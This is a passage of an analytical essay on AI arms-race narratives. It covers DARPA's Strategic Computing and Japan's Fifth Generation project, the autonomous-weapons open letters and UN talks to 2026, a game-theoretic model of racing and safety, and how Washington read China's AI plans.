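Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in 1983. He pointed out that two leading American researchers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had made nearly the same claims in 1958, when they said that machines could already think and would soon handle the full range of human problems. If Americans had been wrong about this for 25 years, a Japanese plan to achieve it in ten was not much of a threat.

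Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed over fears of nuclear war, objected to the programme's military purpose. Its members said DARPA was building "killer robots" and suspected that the programme was a front for Reagan's planned missile defence, known as Star Wars. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of that, but the group's worry about automation was reasonable. DARPA had said in its 1983 plan that a defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

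Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel objected to the plan on practical grounds. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most important computers, wrote that it "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He would have put the money into powerful small computers, which were already improving quickly. Robert Everett, who had helped build the American air defence computers of the 1950s, thought the armed services needed to understand their problems better before they bought more computing power. The panel reported in December 1984, when the programme was already running.

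Some AI researchers were worried too. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he called unlikely: DARPA's vehicles would fail to drive, the Japanese project would achieve nothing, start-ups would collapse and nobody would fund anything connected with AI.

### What became of the two projects

DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later cancelled the pilot's assistant. Computer vision and expert systems, two of the technologies the plan depended on, were the biggest disappointments. The Navy did get two working planning systems, and the research on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. But DARPA never combined the separate parts into the machine intelligence it had promised. Budget cuts in the mid-1980s had made this harder. DARPA moved its attention to very fast computers for scientific calculation, and Congress never asked what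 had happened to the original goal.

The Fifth Generation changed in a similar way. In 1989 its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the main aim was now parallel processing, not language comprehension. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported, in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that the project was ending without having met many of its goals or produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. But the software was written for special machines, and *Tech Monitor* reported that most of the companies involved had built only one prototype each.

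The project did have defenders. Philip Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called it a major success for its effect on Japanese software research and on how governments organise joint research. Another review, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found that Japanese companies gained research experience by lending engineers to the project for three years at a time, but objected that nobody can schedule ten years of basic research in advance.

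Japan and the United States used different methods to try to build machines that could reason, and both ended up with better parallel computers. The most likely explanation is that no one could have built such machines in the 1980s. If so, the United States could not have lost the race that Feigenbaum and McCorduck described, whatever it spent.

### Was the money well spent?

Research can be worth paying for even if the reason given for it is wrong. A paper from the US government's Senior Seminar, written soon after DARPA's programme began and posted by the Nautilus Institute (2012), suggested that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress in computing. Kahn's case for funding neglected researchers did not depend on Japan.

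Roland and Shiman judge that DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme, and better than most. The programme helped show that computers with thousands of processors could do useful work. It also paid for DART, software that planned the loading of military transport. Roland and Shiman report, without checking it, a claim by others that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War was worth everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme. They also find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these years. DARPA deserves little credit for this, because other programmes and private companies contributed and the Japanese had backed the wrong technology.

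The exaggeration also did harm. It helped commit DARPA to showy applications that Kahn had not wanted, while the small computers Brooks recommended improved mostly without DARPA's help. It also contributed to a boom in expert systems, which many companies bought and then found too expensive to maintain. After the boom collapsed, AI researchers went through the long shortage of money and interest that McDermott had warned about, now known as the AI winter. According to Communications of the ACM, it began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades.

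## Warnings of an arms race in autonomous weapons, 2015–2026

In July 2015, more than a thousand AI researchers warned of an arms race because they wanted every country to give up autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Their aim differed from that of the Americans who had cited Soviet missiles and Japanese computers because they wanted their own country to build more. Lewis would call the researchers' warning an appeal for measures against a perceived risk. It had not produced a treaty by December 2026, and some scholars argue that such warnings can help start the race they are meant to prevent.

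### The researchers' letter of 2015

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, helped organise it. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, the institute's co-founder Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers, including 14 current and past presidents of professional bodies, and more than 11,000 other people among the first signatories. By January 2016 the number of researchers had reached 3,037, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the letter.

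The signatories of the 2015 open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades. They wrote that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with them. Their main reason was that an armed quadcopter, unlike a nuclear bomb, doesn't need expensive materials that are hard to obtain. They therefore expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", which every significant military power would mass-produce and terrorists and dictators would buy on the black market.

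The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The proposed ban was narrower than newspaper talk of killer robots suggested, because it left out cruise missiles and drones whose pilots choose the targets. They also thought AI could make battlefields safer for civilians in other ways.

The researchers had less to gain than Lanphier, whose employer sold missiles, or Feigenbaum, whose fellow researchers wanted grants. They asked for no money, but they openly stated their own interest in a ban, which was their fear that AI weapons would tarnish their field and cause a public backlash against it. Most of them would also have given up little under a ban, since by their own account most AI researchers did not want to build weapons.

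The researchers' prediction about timing was roughly right. AFP (2026), in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, reported that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. How far such weapons have spread is less clear. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars. But many military drones still have a pilot who picks the target, and the researchers had excluded those.

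### The founders' letter of 2017

Two years later Walsh collected signatures from 116 founders of robotics and AI firms from 26 countries, according to IEEE Spectrum, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Until then only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of the founders had more to lose than the academics did, because armies buy robots, which makes their warning somewhat better evidence of what they believed.

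The founders called autonomous weapons a possible "third revolution in warfare". In the passage The Washington Times (2017) printed, they said wars could become larger than ever and too fast for humans to follow. They also worried that hackers could take control of the weapons.

What the signatories wanted is less clear. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) asked governments to find ways to "prevent an arms race in these weapons" and to protect civilians, but it did not ask for a ban. Fortune (2017) noted that the demand for "a ban on their use internationally" came from the press release. The vaguer text may have been easier for company founders to sign, but most readers would have seen only the headlines about a ban.

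The founders also complained that the UN had cancelled the first meeting of a new group of government experts on autonomous weapons because a few countries had not paid their dues. They released the letter on the day the meeting was supposed to take place.

### The talks in Geneva

Both groups were trying to influence the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members had met to discuss autonomous weapons in April 2015, before the researchers published their letter. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along". In December 2016 the 123 member states agreed unanimously to begin formal discussions, and 19 of them already wanted a ban. The letter may have helped, but the members were already moving towards that decision.

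The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Agreeing to keep talking is therefore much easier than agreeing on a rule. In 2023 they told the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant the experts could write down what an agreement might contain but not decide whether it would be binding.

The Netherlands chaired the group, which had three years to report. Governments had asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands noted, but it took until September 2026. Automated Decision Research (2026) reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* that 42 countries were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the draft by September 2025, and that more than 70 supported it a year later. The treaty's members held their annual meeting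 in November 2025. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

The experts finally agreed on a text that described the weapons, confirmed that the laws of war apply to them and called for human judgement and control. It also covered ways to reduce risks and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later preparatory meeting, records Austria's delegate complaining that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how people would control them.

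The members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary standards and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) also listed Israel among the opponents. The members gave the expert group two more years to draft an agreement and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

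The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes further than the old one, because it is for drafting an agreement rather than parts of one, but the countries that objected to binding rules can object again in 2028.

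Campaigners have won over many governments. Midway through the November conference, they counted 98 states on their side, although Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* overstates their support in its title. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiations. The coalition also reported that 163 states had backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

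Supporters could take the issue out of the consensus process. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not stop an arms race among the countries most able to develop them, which the researchers had set out to prevent.

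### Can a warning help to start a race?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They argue that the narrative is risky even if nobody is racing, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governments on regulation. It could also make conflict more likely. They don't claim that people invented the race from nothing, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

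Talk alone could start an arms race. Suppose neither country A nor country B is building autonomous drones. A's defence minister tells parliament that B is ahead and asks for money. B's generals read the speech, conclude that A is about to build drones, and start their own programme. A's spies discover it, and the minister can now point to a real rival. This is a security dilemma that begins with a speech instead of an arms purchase. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles worked in much the same way. For AI, researchers could look for this effect in Chinese reactions to American race talk.

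People who oppose an arms race can also spread the idea that one is under way. In 2017 the founders asked governments to prevent an arms race, which implies that one had not yet begun. But The Guardian (2017) reported that they wanted the UN to "prevent the arms race that is currently under way for killer robots", and at least one other outlet used nearly the same words. Readers of these reports would have thought the race had already started.

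This mistake was more serious because the researchers had said in 2015 that a race would be virtually inevitable once a major power pushed ahead. A defence minister who believes that and reads that the race is under way has a good argument for buying autonomous weapons before other countries do. Will Roper used the same premise when he asked the Pentagon to move faster.

A careless sentence in a newspaper does not show that the warnings led any government to arm. Armies have practical reasons to want autonomous weapons, and would want them even if no one had written an open letter. For instance, a drone that can find its own target keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link. In Geneva, too, Russia defended its position with arguments about existing law and human control. There is good evidence that warnings spread talk of an arms race in autonomous weapons, but very little that they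 caused anyone to build the weapons.

Campaigners can reply that governments will not prevent a danger unless somebody warns of it. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay published a week after the 2015 letter, Asaro argued for an agreement before the weapons threatened global security. He pointed out that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did not issue their joint warning about nuclear weapons until ten years after Hiroshima, when several countries were already building them.

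The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people is a good precedent for warning early. Members of the same convention agreed to it before armies had begun to use the lasers in battle. Negotiating the ban required describing the weapon and explaining why it was dangerous. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, so they gave up little by agreeing. Autonomous drones are far more useful to them, so an early warning may not be enough this time.

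The campaigners' reply justifies warning about the weapon better than it justifies warning about a race. The Red Cross asks for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, which makes sense even if only one country has autonomous weapons. The Irish Times (2026), in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, quoted a similar argument from the UN and Red Cross's joint appeal that August, that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Military leaders cannot easily use that argument to justify buying more drones.

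If campaigners never mentioned a race, however, they would find it harder to explain why countries need to agree on limits together. A country that gives up a useful weapon by itself may be weaker than its neighbours. The researchers and founders were right to say that a race could happen and that governments could still stop it, but they had less control over whether newspapers would repeat the second point.

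### A model of racing and safety

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh worry that racing leads people to neglect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already shown mathematically how this could happen. They call the contest an AI arms race, but the competitors are teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, and these teams need not be states or want weapons.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

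A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher by an amount *d*. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than *d* below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can expect a value of just under *s* − *d* from overtaking. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it picks the level at which the two values are equal:

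*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d*/*e*

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it, while staying behind is worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so it has no reason to overtake.

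If enmity doubles to 0.8 and the leader keeps its safety at 0.5, staying behind is worth only 0.1 to the second team, which would rather overtake. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.25 to prevent this. This raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent, although neither team's technology has changed.

The size of the lead varies, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. They compared teams that know everyone's capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

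| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the chance of disaster is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know everyone's capabilities take large risks when they are closely matched, and teams that know only their own take large risks when they are weak. Adding more teams usually raises the chance of disaster, which reaches 83 per cent with five teams that know everyone's capabilities and have an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

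The model does not include race talk. Enmity is fixed at the start, and nobody can lie about how far a rival has got. In practice, race talk might make the teams more hostile, which would raise enmity and lower safety, as in the example. It could also mislead a team about its lead. If enmity is 0.4 and the leader knows it is ahead by 0.2, it will choose safety of 0.5. If someone persuades it that it is ahead by only 0.05, it will choose 0.125. Many Americans made a worse mistake in 1960, when they thought their country was falling behind in missiles although it was ahead.

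Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams, unlike those in the model, may dislike some rivals more than others, have only a vague idea of one another's capabilities and be unsure how safe their own work is. The model also has no government that can inspect the teams or punish the reckless ones. It assumes that precautions make a disaster less likely but always slow a team down, whereas in practice they may help a team compete, because customers may prefer a safer product. Its numbers do not estimate the risk from any real project.

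The model also fits autonomous weapons poorly, because it assumes that only one team can win and that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Many armies can have autonomous drones at once, and a drone that attacks the wrong people mainly harms those people. The V-22 Osprey is a closer comparison for military equipment, because the harm from its skipped tests fell on the people aboard.

The model supports part of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument. It shows that greater enmity between teams trying to build the most powerful AI can make a disaster more likely, even if every team acts rationally and none wants one. It cannot show that talking about a race increases enmity. Showing that would require evidence about how real governments and developers respond to what their rivals say.

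## China's AI plans and how Washington read them, 2017–2026

Most American declarations of an AI race claim that China is trying to beat the United States to the most powerful AI, usually AGI. The public evidence supports only part of this claim. In its plans, the Chinese government mostly wants to use AI to improve industry and public services, and it has not made AGI a national target. But several Chinese companies say that AGI is their goal, and in December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models on the market. Many Americans had made up their minds about China's aims long before then, because of a plan it published in 2017.

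### What the 2017 plan said

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, later called this China's "Sputnik moment". In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan argued that the major developed countries already treated AI as a way to strengthen their economies and protect their security, and that China should do the same. The Obama administration had published its own plan for AI research in October 2016.

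Four China specialists translated the plan for New America, a Washington think tank, within weeks. The State Council wanted China to become a *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation by 2030, a phrase that was hard to put into English because *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major" and Chinese has no equivalent of "the" or "a". The translators chose "the world's primary AI innovation center", which means first place, while "a major centre" would have allowed for others. But the State Council also wanted Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall, so the plan was ambitious on either reading.

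Eric Schmidt, who had run Google and was advising the Pentagon, changed the plan's meaning more when he summarised it for a Washington conference in November 2017.

| Year | Goal in the plan | Schmidt's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries; core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan | China "will have caught up" |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies; industry worth over 400 billion yuan | China "will be better than us" |
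| 2030 | Lead the world overall; become the main, or a major, centre of innovation; industry worth over 1 trillion yuan | China "will dominate the industries of AI" |

Schmidt added, "The government said that," but this was not quite accurate. A country can lead in some technologies without being better overall, and it can be the main centre of innovation without dominating an industry. Schmidt also presented the government's goals as predictions. The sums in yuan were targets for the size of the industry, but some Western accounts described the last one as $150 billion the government would spend.

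Some of the people who raised the alarm had something to sell. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2017 sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, and the think tank CSIS. The two organisations placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked officials from American intelligence agencies for billions of dollars in public funding. He said his company needed the money to keep up with China, which he claimed had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

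A guest on the podcast Computer Says Maybe thinks Americans took the plan as evidence that China had been following a very long-term strategy, because few people in Washington could judge claims about AI independently and few knew China at first hand. The guest also thinks China is far from carrying out such plans in a centralised or seamless way.

Even so, Washington had good reason to read the plan closely, because one of the plan's main tasks was to bring civilian and military AI research closer together. The State Council also wanted China to have its first AI laws, ethical rules and safety assessments by 2025, a goal that Schmidt left out.

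### AI+ and the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's most detailed AI policy since then is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. It calls for adding AI to existing activities such as manufacturing, scientific research and public services, and for raising the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices above 90 per cent by 2030. According to the magazine Transformer, the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the magazine that Chinese leaders ask what the technology can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

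In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government does mention AGI, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing is not committed to any particular approach. Mentioning AGI is still a change from AI+, but the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, had already told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to developing it.

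Both statements are ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work, or just software that many industries can use. American readers who see "AGI" in a translation may find more ambition than the writer intended. Someone who searches Chinese policy for talk of superintelligence could also miss ambitions that officials express in plainer words.

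Analysts also give different accounts of what the government is doing with computing power. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise it, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. But Osaji (2026) points out in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the Five-Year Plan centralises control over where data centres are built. Both accounts can be true, because the government can choose sites for data centres without pooling their chips to train one enormous model. Osaji says the control is meant to make training cheaper, so that Chinese companies can offer inexpensive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, central control would also make it easier for the government to pool the chips later if it decided to.

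### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge makes the best-known case that the AGI race is an American story. He and Stephen Cave had warned about race narratives in 2018. His chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which circulated in 2025 and came out in a book in 2026, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and largely agree.

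*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of what the strongest version of the race story assumes. Its assumptions include that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not dismiss superintelligence and calls it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he considers it a fiction that China is racing to get there.

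In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and considered current methods promising but probably inadequate. Zhipu and DeepSeek both released models in 2024 that, by the pair's account, matched Western ones. The essay's best evidence is that Beijing then put more effort into getting businesses to adopt AI, whereas a government that wanted to win a race to AGI might have put huge sums into a central project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but that American companies are running it against one another and using China as the justification.

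Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. They find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They also doubt that Washington has consistently raced, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling AI chips to China.

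These writers' accounts are not independent of one another. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, and the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. All of them also depend heavily on what Chinese officials publish, which could be misleading. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have, and a government could also keep a real project secret. A very large AI project would be hard to hide, though, because it would need many scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

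The story of an AI arms race could be true, or become true, even if Americans invented it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about who spread the story therefore matters less than his evidence about the Chinese government, some of which is now dated.

### Evidence that China is racing

Chinese AI companies are increasingly open about wanting AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. According to Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also names AGI as a goal, and that other companies talk to investors about self-improving AI. The blogger jacquesthibs, in *Trump on superintelligence*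 (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking these aims so seriously. In his view, the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that let the Americans solve the hard problems of alignment and security first and expect to use the results. This strategy doesn't aim at coming first, but it could still put pressure on the leader, who knows a rival is close behind and spending less on precautions.

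A Chinese company that says it wants AGI may also mean something different by the term than Americans do. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, both argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Thompson quotes the researcher Zilan Qian's explanation that each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has, which is chips in the United States and factories and robot suppliers in China. If Qian is right, Americans who look only for giant data centres could overlook a Chinese AGI project built around robots.

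The money is harder to interpret, because the gap between China and America looks wide or narrow depending on which Chinese company or fund a speaker picks. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu, a start-up, had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. But Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. A month earlier the state-owned Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan in financing for AI-related industries over five years, or about $27 billion a year. Still, American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres, and much of the bank's money would go to ordinary industrial uses of AI.

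There is better evidence of military competition. He and Heeks cite research showing that the Chinese armed forces have been moving towards "intelligentized warfare". Chinese military lawmakers and experts have described these abilities as a "focal point in major power competition", and American generals say much the same. This competition does not require AGI. The evidence supports the narrower claim that both armed forces want better targeting software and drones.

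Whether this is an arms race in Michael Wallace's sense depends partly on spending. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, when Chinese prices were almost flat. That is faster than Wallace's historical norm but below his 10 per cent threshold for an arms race. But the official budget leaves out some military spending and doesn't show how much goes to AI.

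Chinese leaders may also be changing their minds about how powerful AI could become. In September 2026 Sheehan told Thompson that AI was "far and away the technology they care the most about", but that they were not judging every new result by whether AGI was close. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article warned of a *zhineng baofa*, which can mean the "intelligence explosion" of Western theory or, more loosely, an "intelligence burst". It did not call for slowing down, and a government that takes superintelligence seriously might want either to limit it or to build it first.

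### How far behind China is

The gap between Chinese and American models was small by late 2026. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare the best downloadable models with the best publicly available closed ones, and put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) gives estimates of three to six months for Chinese AI as a whole and adds that the gap is closing. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race*, Liang had once put the gap at one or two years but thought China's tendency to imitate was the bigger problem.

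Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity, which has more direct military value than most skills. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released. China has far less computing power, so it may struggle to serve as many users or to keep up if training requires more computing power. Other measures favour China. In 2024 it received 74.2 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide, against 12.1 per cent for the United States, according to the Green European Journal. Patents vary widely in quality, so these shares are weak evidence of whose AI is better.

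Talk of Chinese competition in 2026 was much better founded than talk of Soviet missile superiority in 1960, because Chinese companies had produced models close to the best. These scores did not justify warnings that the United States had already fallen behind, but a warning that it could soon fall behind was reasonable.

The value of a three-month lead depends on how AI develops. If AI continues to spread through the economy as electricity did, the country with the slightly weaker model may benefit more, provided its businesses use AI better. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress", including efficiency and adoption. If AI begins to speed up its own development very quickly, even a few months could be decisive, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued.

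A small gap also cannot show what the Chinese government intends. American forecasters in the 1950s confused the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number they would build, and inferring a state race to AGI from Kimi's test scores would be a similar mistake. The scores do mean that if Beijing decided to race, it would start close behind the United States. That is the best reason for Americans to prepare for a race, even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China has not joined one.

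### How China hears and uses race talk

American talk of an AI race can make it harder for people in China to argue for limits on AI. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and opened it with the words "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". Samm Sacks of New America, who was in Shanghai, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had brought up this line. The participant said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

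A Chinese official who proposes slower or more careful development can be accused of helping the Americans win, just as opponents of AI regulation in Washington say that regulation would help China. But this remark comes from one unnamed person, and Sacks is herself critical of describing AI development as a race. The remark does not show that China dropped or weakened any particular rule.

Chinese officials also gain from the rivalry. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an AI governance plan that called for "global solidarity", which made China look cooperative beside an American government that wanted dominance. Chinese officials have called talk of a new cold war an "attack and smear" campaign and accused Washington of a "cold war mentality" when it restricts Chinese companies. These statements have probably helped to spread the idea of a cold war over AI, according to He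 and Heeks. China's denials that it is racing deserve the same caution as American claims that it is, because Beijing wants other countries to buy Chinese technology and wants Washington to lift its restrictions.

At home, Chinese state media tell the public that China is winning. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the news agency Xinhua celebrated it as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. DeepSeek had trained the model on reduced-specification chips that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official statements with discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. American officials took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls leaked and should be tighter, while a writer for Xinhua's website took it as proof that they had failed and only forced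 Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu were more careful, cheering DeepSeek but pointing out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

The triumphant version suits Chinese companies too, since it presents a commercial product as a national achievement and lets them appeal to patriotism when seeking customers and state support. It can also mislead Americans, since a US senator who reads that China has taken the lead may not realise that state media were writing for a domestic audience.

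Liu and Widder argue that race claims lead to spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of a race. There is some evidence for this in China, where the chip controls gave the government a strong reason to build up its own chip industry. But Chinese officials would probably have reacted to losing the chips even if no American had ever mentioned a race, so their response is better evidence of the effect of export controls than of the effect of words alone.

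### Suspicion of Chinese and Asian American scientists

Talk of an AI race can also affect people who are not involved in either government's plans. In a 2024 article in *Big Data & Society*, Kerry McInerney argues that American writing about an AI race revives an old fear of Asia, and calls the new version the "Yellow Techno-Peril". McInerney followed the coverage through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 and analysed the language of articles that seemed relevant.

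One journalist traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which Chinese citizens accept controls on their civil liberties. In July 2023 US Air Force general Richard Moore suggested that American military AI would be more ethical because the United States was a "Judeo-Christian society". McInerney objects that such language turns a dispute between governments into a clash of civilisations, in which cooperation looks pointless and all Chinese people look like agents of the state.

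McInerney compares this with the hostility towards Japan in the 1980s, when Feigenbaum and McCorduck were warning about Japanese computers. In 1982 two men in Detroit beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman who had nothing to do with Japanese cars, and blamed him for American job losses in the car industry.

The main recent example is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in November 2018 to combat economic espionage. That year FBI director Christopher Wray called China a "whole-of-society" threat that needed a whole-of-society response. *MIT Technology Review* later found that the initiative had grown from a programme against espionage into a label for almost any case with a link to China. Of the people charged, 88 per cent were of Chinese heritage.

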